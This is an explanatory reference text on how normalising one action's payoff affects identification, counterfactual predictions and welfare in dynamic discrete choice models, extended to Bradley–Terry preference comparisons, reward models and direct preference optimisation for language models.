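The economist has two frequencies from which to estimate three unknowns. Suppose we raise both the entry cost and the scrap value by w, and lower the fixed cost by 0.1w a year. The firm pays w more to enter and gets it back when it leaves. At a discount factor of 0.9, the yearly saving exactly compensates for the delay in getting w back, however long the firm stays, so the change doesn't affect when it enters or leaves. In the general test for action-independent terms, W is w for a firm inside the market and 0 for a firm outside.

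By choosing w, an economist can make any one of the three costs zero. Each row of this table produces the same behaviour.

| | Fixed cost | Entry cost | Scrap value |
|---|---|---|---|
| True firm | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| Scrap value set to zero | 1.3 | 2 | 0 |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 0 | 15 | 13 |
| Entry cost set to zero | 1.5 | 0 | −2 |

In the last row, the firm has to pay 2 to leave.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki (2013) prove in *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* that behaviour determines only two combinations of the three costs. One is the entry cost minus the scrap value, which is 2 in every row. The other is the fixed cost plus the entry cost minus the discounted scrap value expected next year, which is 3.3 in every row. Observing several competing firms gives the economist more ways to test the model but doesn't separate the three costs.

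Aguirregabiria and Suzuki find that most of the applications they review set the scrap value to zero, and some set the fixed cost to zero. They warn that readers can then misinterpret the other estimates. In one example, a firm must buy a machine to enter, pays property tax on it every year and sells it on leaving. Suppose the tax is 1% of the machine's price and the firm recovers 70% of the price when it sells. An economist who sets the scrap value to zero will estimate that the machine adds 8% of its price to the yearly fixed cost, and may mistake all of that for tax. The other 7% is what the firm gives up each year by keeping a machine it could sell. Setting the entry cost to zero instead would raise the estimate to 11%.

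### Setting one action's payoff to zero

Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar proved in 2002 that two payoff functions produce the same choice probabilities exactly when they differ by an action-independent term. Such a term has the form W − γPW, where W is a function of the state and PW is its expected value in the next state.

The usual response is to pick one action and set its payoff to zero in every state. Kang calls this the anchor action and shows that it determines everything else. For the firm, suppose the anchor is not operating, which means that the scrap value is zero. In a softmax model with λ at 1, the value of a state is the value of taking the anchor action there minus the logarithm of that action's probability. A firm that stays out gets nothing now and is outside again next year, so

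V(out) = 0.9 × V(out) − log 0.696, which gives V(out) = 3.62

V(in) = 0.9 × V(out) − log 0.237 = 4.70

With these values, Cao and colleagues' formula gives an operating payoff of 0.2 for a firm already in the market and −1.8 for an entrant. Since variable profit is 1.5, the fixed cost must be 1.3 and the entry cost 2, as in the second row of the table.

Kang describes the anchor as "a *normalization*, not a restriction", because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. That is right if we judge preferences by the behaviour they produce in this market, since a model with no scrap value can fit any pair of frequencies. But a scrap value of zero is also a claim about the firm, which is false here. In *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function*, Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu (2026) call the assumption "not innocuous" because it can affect both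 the other estimates and the predictions.

### What the arbitrary choice does to predictions

If R is the true payoff function, the economist's estimate is R + W − γPW for some unknown W. The question is whether W affects the prediction.

Suppose first that a government changes the payoffs by known amounts g and leaves the transitions unchanged. The economist adds g to the estimate, giving (R + g) + W − γPW. This still differs from the true new payoffs only by W − γPW, which does not affect firms' choices, so the prediction is right for any W.

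Now suppose the transitions change from P to P̃. The economist still uses the old estimate, which we can rewrite as

R + W − γPW = R + (W − γP̃W) + γ(P̃ − P)W

The term in brackets does not affect the firm's choices under the new transitions. The last term usually does, so it acts like an extra payoff introduced by the economist's choice of normalisation.

The next table shows how the four versions of the firm respond to three changes. In the first, the government gives each entrant a grant of 1. In the second, it cuts the entry cost by 20%. In the third, payoffs stay the same, but a firm that operates has a 20% chance each year of losing its uninsured premises to a fire and starting the next year outside the market. Each cell gives the predicted chance that an outside firm enters, then the chance that an inside firm stays. The current figures are 30% and 76%.

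| Payoffs used | Grant of 1 | Entry cost cut by 20% | Risk of fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| True firm | 42%, 67% | 42%, 67% | 13%, 52% |
| Scrap value set to zero | 42%, 67% | 35%, 73% | 25%, 71% |
| Fixed cost set to zero | 42%, 67% | 67%, 43% | 2%, 11% |
| Entry cost set to zero | 42%, 67% | 30%, 76% | 36%, 80% |

All the versions give the same result for the grant, but their results for the 20% cut differ because each version has a different entry cost. The true cut is 1, but it is 0.4 in the second version, 3 in the third and zero in the fourth. In the third version, the cut lowers the entry cost to 12, which is below the scrap value of 13, so a firm can make money just by entering and leaving.

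The true firm has a 0.2 probability of losing its scrap value of 3 to fire, which, after discounting, makes operating worse by 0.54 a year. An economist who has set the scrap value to zero leaves out this loss and predicts too much entry. The fourth version gets the sign wrong and predicts that a risk of fire will attract firms, because a fire spares them the supposed cost of leaving.

Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, found the same pattern in a simulated industry. When they set the fixed cost to zero, the estimated model overestimated how much a proportional entry subsidy would increase turnover and welfare. When they set the scrap value to zero, its predictions could go in the wrong direction, because the estimated entry cost can then be negative. If that cost is −1, a 20% cut changes it to −0.8, so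 the subsidy makes entry less rewarding in the model.

Aguirregabiria and Suzuki also report large errors in a numerical example, some of which reverse the sign of the estimated effect. They are especially concerned with predictions about land prices. Suppose a rezoning plan raises the expected resale value of a firm's land next year from 3 to 4. Operating this year is then worth 0.9 more to the firm, because it will have the land to sell. A model that sets the scrap value to zero omits this gain. Although no single firm controls land prices, each firm chooses whether to own land, so the missing term isn't purely exogenous.

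### A test for other policies

Kalouptsidi and colleagues give a condition that covers almost any change to payoffs, transitions or available actions. They first express the payoffs of each action a in terms of those of a reference action J:

R_a = A_a R_J + b_a, where A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_J)⁻¹

Here R_a lists the payoffs of action a in every state, and P_a holds its transition probabilities. A_a and b_a can both be calculated from the data, so the only unknowns are R_J, the payoffs of J. A prediction about behaviour is safe exactly when it would be the same for every R_J. If a policy changes only the transitions, every A_a must therefore stay the same, which an economist can check without estimating any payoffs.

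Multiplying every payoff by the same number is safe because it also multiplies W, so the term stays hidden. Removing an action is also safe as long as the states stay the same, because each remaining action's hidden term still matches its transitions.

Percentage changes are rarely safe. Kalouptsidi and colleagues prove that the percentage must at least be the same for every action in a given state. If it differs in every state, the prediction is safe only if all the actions have the same transition probabilities, meaning the agent's choices have no effect on the future. This affects John Rust's classic model of when a bus company should replace an engine. Rust varied the replacement cost to predict how many engines the company would buy at each price, and assumed that this cost was the same at every mileage. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that if the cost might depend on the old engine's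 mileage, behaviour doesn't determine the effect of raising it by 10%.

Economists also ask what one group would do with another group's payoffs. One labour market study replaced the preferences and costs of women from minorities with those of white women, and a study of the cement industry swapped entry costs from before and after a change in environmental law. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that observed behaviour is usually not enough to answer such questions. If an economist transfers the whole payoff function from one group to another, the problem is the same as when transitions change, because the estimate contains a hidden term that fits the first group's transitions but is used with the second group's.

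Their study of farmland in the United States shows that a normalisation can leave one prediction unchanged while distorting another. Landowners decide each year whether to plant crops, and switching between uses is costly. An earlier model by Scott had set some of the switching costs to zero. They added data on land sales, using the price of a field to measure its value to the owner, and rejected the assumption that those costs were zero. Both versions of the model predicted the same long-run response to a lasting change in crop returns, but they predicted opposite responses to a rise in the cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause.

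### Sunshine, behaviour and welfare

The gardener's reward for sunshine can't be inferred from her watering in any climate that she can't influence, as with the greenhouses in two towns. W then depends only on the weather, so the extra payoff γ(P̃ − P)W also depends only on the weather and is the same for every action. An economist who sets the reward for sunshine to zero will therefore still predict her watering correctly.

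But the economist can predict her watering correctly without knowing whether she is better off. Suppose her climate becomes like that of the second town, where each day is sunny with probability 0.3. For an optimal gardener on a rainy day with dry soil, the expected total reward falls from 73.25 to 44. With the reward for sunshine set to zero, the total is 17 before and after, so the economist correctly predicts that she will go on watering but wrongly reports that the new climate leaves her no worse off. If she hated sunshine as much as she now loves it, the change would make her better off by the same 29.25. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show more generally that identifying behaviour under a new policy is necessary but not sufficient for identifying welfare.

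Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, gives a rule that applies to all of these cases, much like the one Skalse and colleagues use for rewards. A prediction doesn't depend on the normalisation if and only if all versions that are indistinguishable under the model give the same answer. Otherwise, any single answer comes from the normalisation, not the model. Gao adds that only the original model shows which versions are indistinguishable. A table of estimates with a scrap value of zero looks the same whether the economist measured the zero or chose it.

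By this rule, choice probabilities and market shares don't depend on the normalisation in the standard models that Gao examines, but levels of welfare and percentage changes in welfare generally do. Changes in welfare measured in money are sometimes unaffected. Suppose the gardener's water becomes free. She was watering every day at a cost of 1, so her total rises by 10 whether or not the economist includes sunshine. But the percentage gain is 59% without sunshine (from 17 to 27) and 14% with it (from 73.25 to 83.25).

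Gao compares this to temperature. Warming from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius but 3.6% in kelvins, because the two scales have different zeros. The kelvin scale starts at a physical minimum, but the economist can't find a natural zero for the gardener's welfare by observing her watering.

### Choosing one version or reporting the range

There is a good case for normalising. Without some extra assumption, an economist can't give a single estimate of any of the firm's three costs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues point out that any assumptions sufficient to identify the payoffs amount to fixing those of a reference action, so other methods also involve this choice. Many policies also change payoffs by known amounts, including the tuition subsidies, payments for scrapping old cars and attendance bonuses for teachers in rural India that economists have studied with these models. An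 economist who only wants to predict responses to such policies can safely set the scrap value to zero.

An economist can also assume a particular formula for payoffs. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that this makes most published predictions about more volatile markets identifiable, as long as the formula is right. Hao, Kasahara and Shimotsu instead use general restrictions from economic theory, such as that a farmer's payoff from a crop rises with its market profitability. Such restrictions can sometimes identify payoffs without setting any action's payoff to zero. They can also narrow down the discount factor, which economists usually assume to be between 0.9 and 0.99. For one group of farmers in Iowa, the crop restriction places it between 0.681 and 0.848.

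If the missing payoff has a market price, the economist can look it up. Kalouptsidi used the prices of new ships and of ships sold for demolition to measure entry costs and scrap values in shipping, and found that scrap values varied greatly with market conditions. Setting them all to zero would therefore have been a poor approximation.

When no such data exist, the economist can report the full range of predictions that fit the available data. If we assume only that the firm's scrap value, entry cost and fixed cost are not negative, the scrap value s can be anything from 0 to 13, with an entry cost of s + 2 and a fixed cost of 1.3 − 0.1s. A 20% cut in the entry cost would then raise the chance of entry from 30% to between 35% and 67%, while the risk of fire would lower it to between 2% and 25%. These ranges are wide, but every value in them gives the same direction for each effect, which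 the version with no entry cost got wrong.

Further assumptions narrow the ranges. If the economist knows that firms never recover more than 70% of their entry cost, the scrap value is at most 4.67. The chance of entry is then between 35% and 47% after the cut, and between 9% and 25% with the risk of fire. *Partial Identification and Inference for Dynamic Models and Counterfactuals* develops this approach for real data, where the economist also has to allow for sampling error. It applies the method to simulated firms and to the export decisions of Colombian manufacturers, and shows how added restrictions shrink the ranges. Christensen and Connault (2019), in *Counterfactual Sensitivity and Robustness*, calculate similar ranges by relaxing another convenient assumption, the one about the distribution of the private shocks.

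When the answer depends on the normalisation, reporting a range is more honest than reporting a single number, and it shows a policymaker which extra fact would be worth collecting. But a range takes more work and can be too wide to be useful. The gardener's behaviour sets no limits on how much the new climate changes her welfare. If the economist assumes that a sunny day is worth between −10 and 10 to the gardener, the change could leave her anywhere from 29.25 worse off to 29.25 better off, and both limits come from the assumption.

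## Asking for comparisons: weather days and language-model prompts

An economist who can't tell whether a rainier climate leaves the gardener 29.25 better or worse off could simply ask her whether she likes the sun. (The greenhouse calculations in this section, and the small numerical examples about language models, are original to this reference.)

The standard model of such answers is the Bradley–Terry model. According to Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced it in 1929, Bradley and Terry formalised it in 1952, and it has since become common in sports statistics and psychology. If options A and B have rewards r_A and r_B, the chance that a person prefers A is

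P(A over B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Only the difference matters. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%.

This is the softmax formula for an entropy-regularised agent with two options and λ = 1, so asking for comparisons doesn't require a new theory of choice. When the gardener chose between watering and waiting, the weather was the same for both options, so its reward cancelled. Asking the gardener to compare a sunny day with a rainy one works because the weather then differs between the options and its reward no longer cancels.

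### Asking the gardener about sunshine

Suppose the observer asks her to compare a sunny day with a rainy one, with the same soil, chores and following days. The rewards differ by 10, so she prefers the rainy day only about once in 22,000 answers. If she hated the sun as much as she loves it, she would prefer the rainy day almost every time. Under this model, one answer is nearly enough to tell whether she loves or hates the sun, which the observer could not learn from years of watching her water.

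Finding out *how much* she likes the sun is harder, because she would give almost the same answers if a sunny day were worth 20. By the usual large-sample formula, the observer would need 2.2 million answers to estimate the difference with a standard error of 0.1. Offering her two nearly equal options works better, such as a sunny day with nine extra chores, each as unpleasant as watering, and a rainy day with none. She then chooses the sunny day 73% of the time, and about 510 answers give the same precision.

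The wording of the question matters too. If the observer forgets to say that the following days are the same, the person answering may think of a sunny day as the start of a sunny spell. She would then compare 71.875 with 56.25, and the observer would conclude that a single sunny day is worth 15.625.

### Fragments and complete histories

Skalse and colleagues prove a general result about how much comparisons can reveal. They call a run of consecutive steps a trajectory fragment. A fragment can start in any state and have any length, even zero, as long as every step is possible. They assume that a person compares fragments by their discounted total reward, following the Bradley–Terry formula with a known amount of noise, and that the observer has unlimited answers to every question.

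- **Theorem 3.8.** Comparisons of possible fragments determine the reward function up to a mask of impossible transitions.
- **Theorem 3.9.** Comparisons of complete possible histories from real starting states determine it up to a mask of unreachable transitions and potential shaping in which Φ is the same in every starting state.

Fragments reveal so much because the observer can ask for a comparison between a single step and an empty fragment, whose total reward is zero. The log-odds of preferring the step are then proportional to its reward, so the observer can measure the reward of every possible step separately.

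An observer comparing complete histories can compare only their total rewards. Potential shaping changes the total of an endless history by exactly −Φ(start), so if Φ is the same in every starting state, both totals change by the same amount. The table applies the two theorems to terms that the gardener's behaviour with the good hose doesn't reveal.

| Reward term | Watching her | Comparing complete histories | Comparing fragments |
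|---|---|---|---|
| 10 for each sunny day | hidden | revealed | revealed |
| 2 every day for a sea view | hidden | hidden | revealed |
| 2 more for moist soil and 1.8 less for watering, if she always starts with dry soil | hidden | hidden | revealed |
| −50 for a day with a flooded bed, if it can never flood | hidden | hidden | revealed |

Comparing complete histories reveals how much she values sunshine, because two histories can differ only in the weather. It doesn't reveal how much she values the sea view, which is in all of them. The third term separates the original gardener from her double. Its parts cancel over a complete history but may not cancel over a fragment, which can stop after she has watered and before she gets any benefit, or begin with the bed already flooded.

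The observer learns something new about starting points even from comparisons of complete histories. If the hiker compares a walk from one car park with a walk from another, her answers show how much more she likes the first.

The sea view adds a constant reward, which is the same for any two fragments of equal length, so the observer can detect it only by asking her to compare fragments of different lengths. She would have to compare a day in the greenhouse with no day at all, and it isn't obvious what she should imagine.

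Neither theorem covers what the observer never asks about. For example, soil cannot be moist the day after she waits, so no possible fragment includes that outcome. The observer could still ask her about it, and would need to before installing an automatic sprinkler. A question can also leave out something that matters to her, such as her neighbours' crops, and her answer will then depend on whether she thinks of it.

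Both theorems also rely on the gardener making mistakes in exactly the assumed way. As with observed behaviour, how often she makes mistakes is informative, so noisy comparisons reveal more than perfect ones, as Skalse and colleagues point out. If she were perfectly consistent, the observer would have to find the number of chores at which she changes her mind.

### Two answers to the same prompt

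Comparisons can lose the term again if both options share it. This happens routinely when developers train language models, programs that write answers to prompts such as questions. Developers often train a second program, called a reward model, to score the answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual method. A person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt, and the developers fit the reward model to many such choices using the Bradley–Terry formula.

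The user writes the prompt before the language model answers, so the answer can't affect that prompt, just as watering can't affect the weather. (In a long conversation, earlier answers can influence later prompts, but each comparison is still between answers to the same prompt.) If the two answers score 2 and 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that a person prefers the first, and it gives the same chance if they score 102 and 101. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states more generally that adding any function of the prompt alone to the scores leaves every preference probability unchanged.

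Fang and colleagues note that a global ranking is possible only if a chain of comparisons connects all the options. Comparing answers to the same prompt never connects them to answers to other prompts, so 10,000 prompts produce 10,000 separate groups of answers, each with its own undetermined constant.

A reward model still returns a number for every answer to every prompt. One neural network computes all these scores, so scores for different prompts are related, but that relation comes from the network's design and training, and the comparisons provide no test of it.

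### How direct preference optimisation uses the freedom

Once developers have a reward model r(x, y) for an answer y to a prompt x, they usually train the language model to get high scores without moving too far from a reference version of itself. A number β sets how heavily they penalise such movement. The best policy is then

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β)/Z(x)

where Z(x) is whatever makes the probabilities add up to 1. Computing Z(x) would mean adding up a term for every possible answer, which is far too expensive.

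Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to avoid this. They rearranged the formula to give the reward:

r(x, y) = β log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when this expression goes into the Bradley–Terry formula for two answers to the same prompt. Developers can therefore skip the reward model and adjust the language model directly until its probabilities predict people's choices.

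Rafailov and colleagues call two reward functions equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt. They prove that equivalent functions give the same preferences and the same best policy, and that their method selects the one function in each equivalent group for which Z(x) = 1. Suppose a prompt has two possible answers, the reference model gives each a probability of ½, and β is 1. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0.38 and −0.62, as do scores of 102 and 101 and scores of −2 and −3. In all three cases, the trained model gives the first answer 73% of the time.

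This is the same choice as giving every state a value of zero in Cao and colleagues' formula. It works well for training a language model to answer prompts. In a test on summarising forum posts, GPT-4 preferred the new method's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% at best for a standard method that uses a separate reward model. But you can't tell from the reward that the new method implies whether the available answers to a prompt are all excellent or all terrible.

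### When the prompt-only term matters

The term does not affect which answer to a given prompt scores highest, but it matters when someone uses the scores for anything other than comparing answers to the same prompt.

A developer might keep the best-scoring 30% of a large collection of answers as training data. If one prompt's scores are all 100 too high, the developer will keep all its answers. Similarly, an application that shows users only answers scoring above some threshold will show all of that prompt's answers.

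Transforming the scores before combining them with others can even change which answer to a single prompt scores highest. Suppose a developer maps scores into the range from 0 to 1 with the function 1/(1 + exp(−r)), then adds 0.1 for a short answer. Scores of 2 and 1 become 0.88 and 0.73. If only the second answer is short, its score rises to 0.83 and it still loses. Scores of 102 and 101 both become almost exactly 1, so the bonus makes the second answer win. If the developer added the bonus to the original scores instead, the first answer would win in both cases.

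### What happens when researchers remove the term

*Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) measured how prompt-level differences in scores affect which answers are selected. The main test used 378 prompts with four answers each, and people had rated the answers for helpfulness from 0 to 4. Six reward models scored the answers, and the researchers kept each model's top 30%. The selected answers had an average rating between 3.20 and 3.33, compared with 2.83 for a random selection.

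They then tried to remove the prompt-level part. For each prompt, they generated 12 more answers with other language models, averaged the reward model's scores for them, and subtracted that average from the scores of the original four. Subtracting the average can't change the order of answers to the same prompt, but it made the selection worse for all six reward models, by between 0.07 and 0.33 points. In another test, a program checked whether answers followed instructions exactly, and the share of selected answers that passed fell by 6 to 11 percentage points.

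Three of the six reward models had learnt from pairwise preferences, which contain no information about how to compare prompts. The prompt-level part of their scores could therefore have been noise, but these models lost between 0.15 and 0.33 points. The likely reason is that a network that learns to recognise a clear, accurate answer within each prompt also gives higher scores to prompts where most answers are clear and accurate. Pairwise preferences don't guarantee this, so a developer has to test for it, as Modrzejewski and Radzikowski did.

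Their subtraction also removes more than an arbitrary constant. The average score of the 12 extra answers depends partly on how well other language models can answer that prompt, so the method favours answers that beat those models over answers that are good. The experiment is therefore evidence against this particular correction, but it doesn't show that the original scores are properly comparable. On a second set of prompts, differences between prompts accounted for 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores, but about 0% of the variation in human ratings. When the researchers set a threshold that kept 30% of answers in half of the first set, it kept 46% to 60% of answers in the second set for five of the six models.

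Ratings can show how answers to different prompts compare, which same-prompt comparisons cannot. A person who gives one answer a 4 and another a 2 has compared them even if the prompts differ. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on 5,239 prompts with four rated answers each. Some learnt to match each prompt's average rating, some learnt averages that the researchers had shuffled between prompts, and some learnt only the differences within each prompt. On 1,123 new prompts, the larger models with correct averages selected answers rated 0.118 points higher than those selected by models that learnt only differences, and 0.111 higher than those selected by models with shuffled averages. The models that learnt only differences were slightly better at ranking answers to the same prompt (76.1% accuracy against 75.3%). The rating gains were modest, and a preliminary test found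 no benefit from training a language model on the selected answers.

*WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model to place all answers on a single scale, using ratings of satisfaction drawn from users' reactions in real conversations. Its developers report that its scores are more comparable between prompts than those of conventional reward models. In Modrzejewski and Radzikowski's main test, its selection had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six.

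### Comparing answers to different prompts

Another solution is to ask people to compare answers to *different* prompts. Each comparison connects the answers to one prompt with the answers to another, so connecting 10,000 prompts takes at least 9,999 comparisons, unless the observer assumes that similar prompts have similar constants.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, recommend such comparisons for another reason. They assume that people make fewer mistakes when two answers differ more in quality. A language model's answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, while answers to different prompts tend to differ more. They prove that, under fairly general conditions, comparisons between answers to randomly chosen prompts are on average at least as accurate as comparisons between answers to the same prompt.

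In one of their examples, people label 67.5% of same-prompt pairs correctly, and doubling the variance of answer quality raises this to 72.5%. Comparing answers across prompts would have the same effect if average quality varied as much between prompts as answer quality varies within a prompt.

This assumes that people can compare a poem with a piece of tax advice as reliably as they can compare two poems. *Reviving The Classics* (2025) notes that comparisons across prompts make sense if people's judgements come from a single reward function, and that they might help a reward model learn how prompts are related. But it warns that the reward may change so abruptly from one prompt to another that such comparisons are of little use.

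The question is also ambiguous. Someone who prefers good advice about chest pain to a good limerick may mean that the advice is better written or that its subject matters more. Either meaning determines the missing constant, but a developer choosing training data and a hospital deciding which questions to answer first would need different constants.

### How far to trust the answers

One objection is that the gardener loses nothing by misreporting how she feels about sunshine, whereas her plants stop growing if she waters too little. She has never had to choose the weather, so she may never have considered how many chores a sunny day is worth. She may also say what she thinks the observer wants to hear.

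Asking more people doesn't help if they all make the same mistake. In one derivation of the Bradley–Terry model, Sun and colleagues assume that each person judges an option by its true reward plus a personal bias, and that these biases do not favour either option overall. If gardeners in general instead overstate the value of a sunny day by 4, the observer will conclude that it is worth 14, and the model will still fit their answers perfectly. Cyclic preferences are easier to detect because, as Fang and colleagues point out, no set of scores can explain a strong preference for A over B, B over C and C over A. But a steady bias towards sunshine produces no such cycles, because it acts exactly like additional reward.

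People also disagree about options they can see. When Rafailov and colleagues asked volunteers to compare summaries, pairs of volunteers agreed 65% of the time when the two methods being compared were closely matched and 87% of the time when one won by a wide margin.

The gardener's watering provides no evidence about whether she likes sunshine, so even unreliable answers are an improvement. Suppose the observer thinks she is equally likely to love or hate the sun, and that there is a 20% chance she would claim to love it whatever she felt, but that she would otherwise answer truthfully. If she says she loves it, the probability that she does rises from 50% to 83%.

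She has also lived through hundreds of sunny and rainy days and knows how she felt on them. She can't control sun, rain or floods, but her answer about a flood deserves less trust because she has never seen one.

The observer can partly check her answers against her behaviour. How she waters with two different hoses shows that a day with moist soil is worth three times as much to her as avoiding one watering. If her stated comparisons give the same ratio, the observer has some reason to trust what she says about sunshine. The match is not conclusive, because she has had much more practice weighing moist soil against the chore of watering.

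How quickly she answers may help show how strong her preference is, since people often decide faster when their preference is stronger. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) uses this pattern but compares response times only within groups, such as answers from the same person, because some people are faster than others. In simulations, it matched the accuracy of an ordinary Bradley–Terry model with 61% to 83% of the data. The response times in those simulations were artificial, and people can also answer quickly out of politeness.

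The observer can also attach consequences to the gardener's answers. If she knows that a robot will use them to decide whether to draw the blind, she has a reason to answer truthfully, because misleading it would lose her the sunshine. But if she shares the greenhouse with someone who prefers shade, she may gain by exaggerating how much she likes sun.
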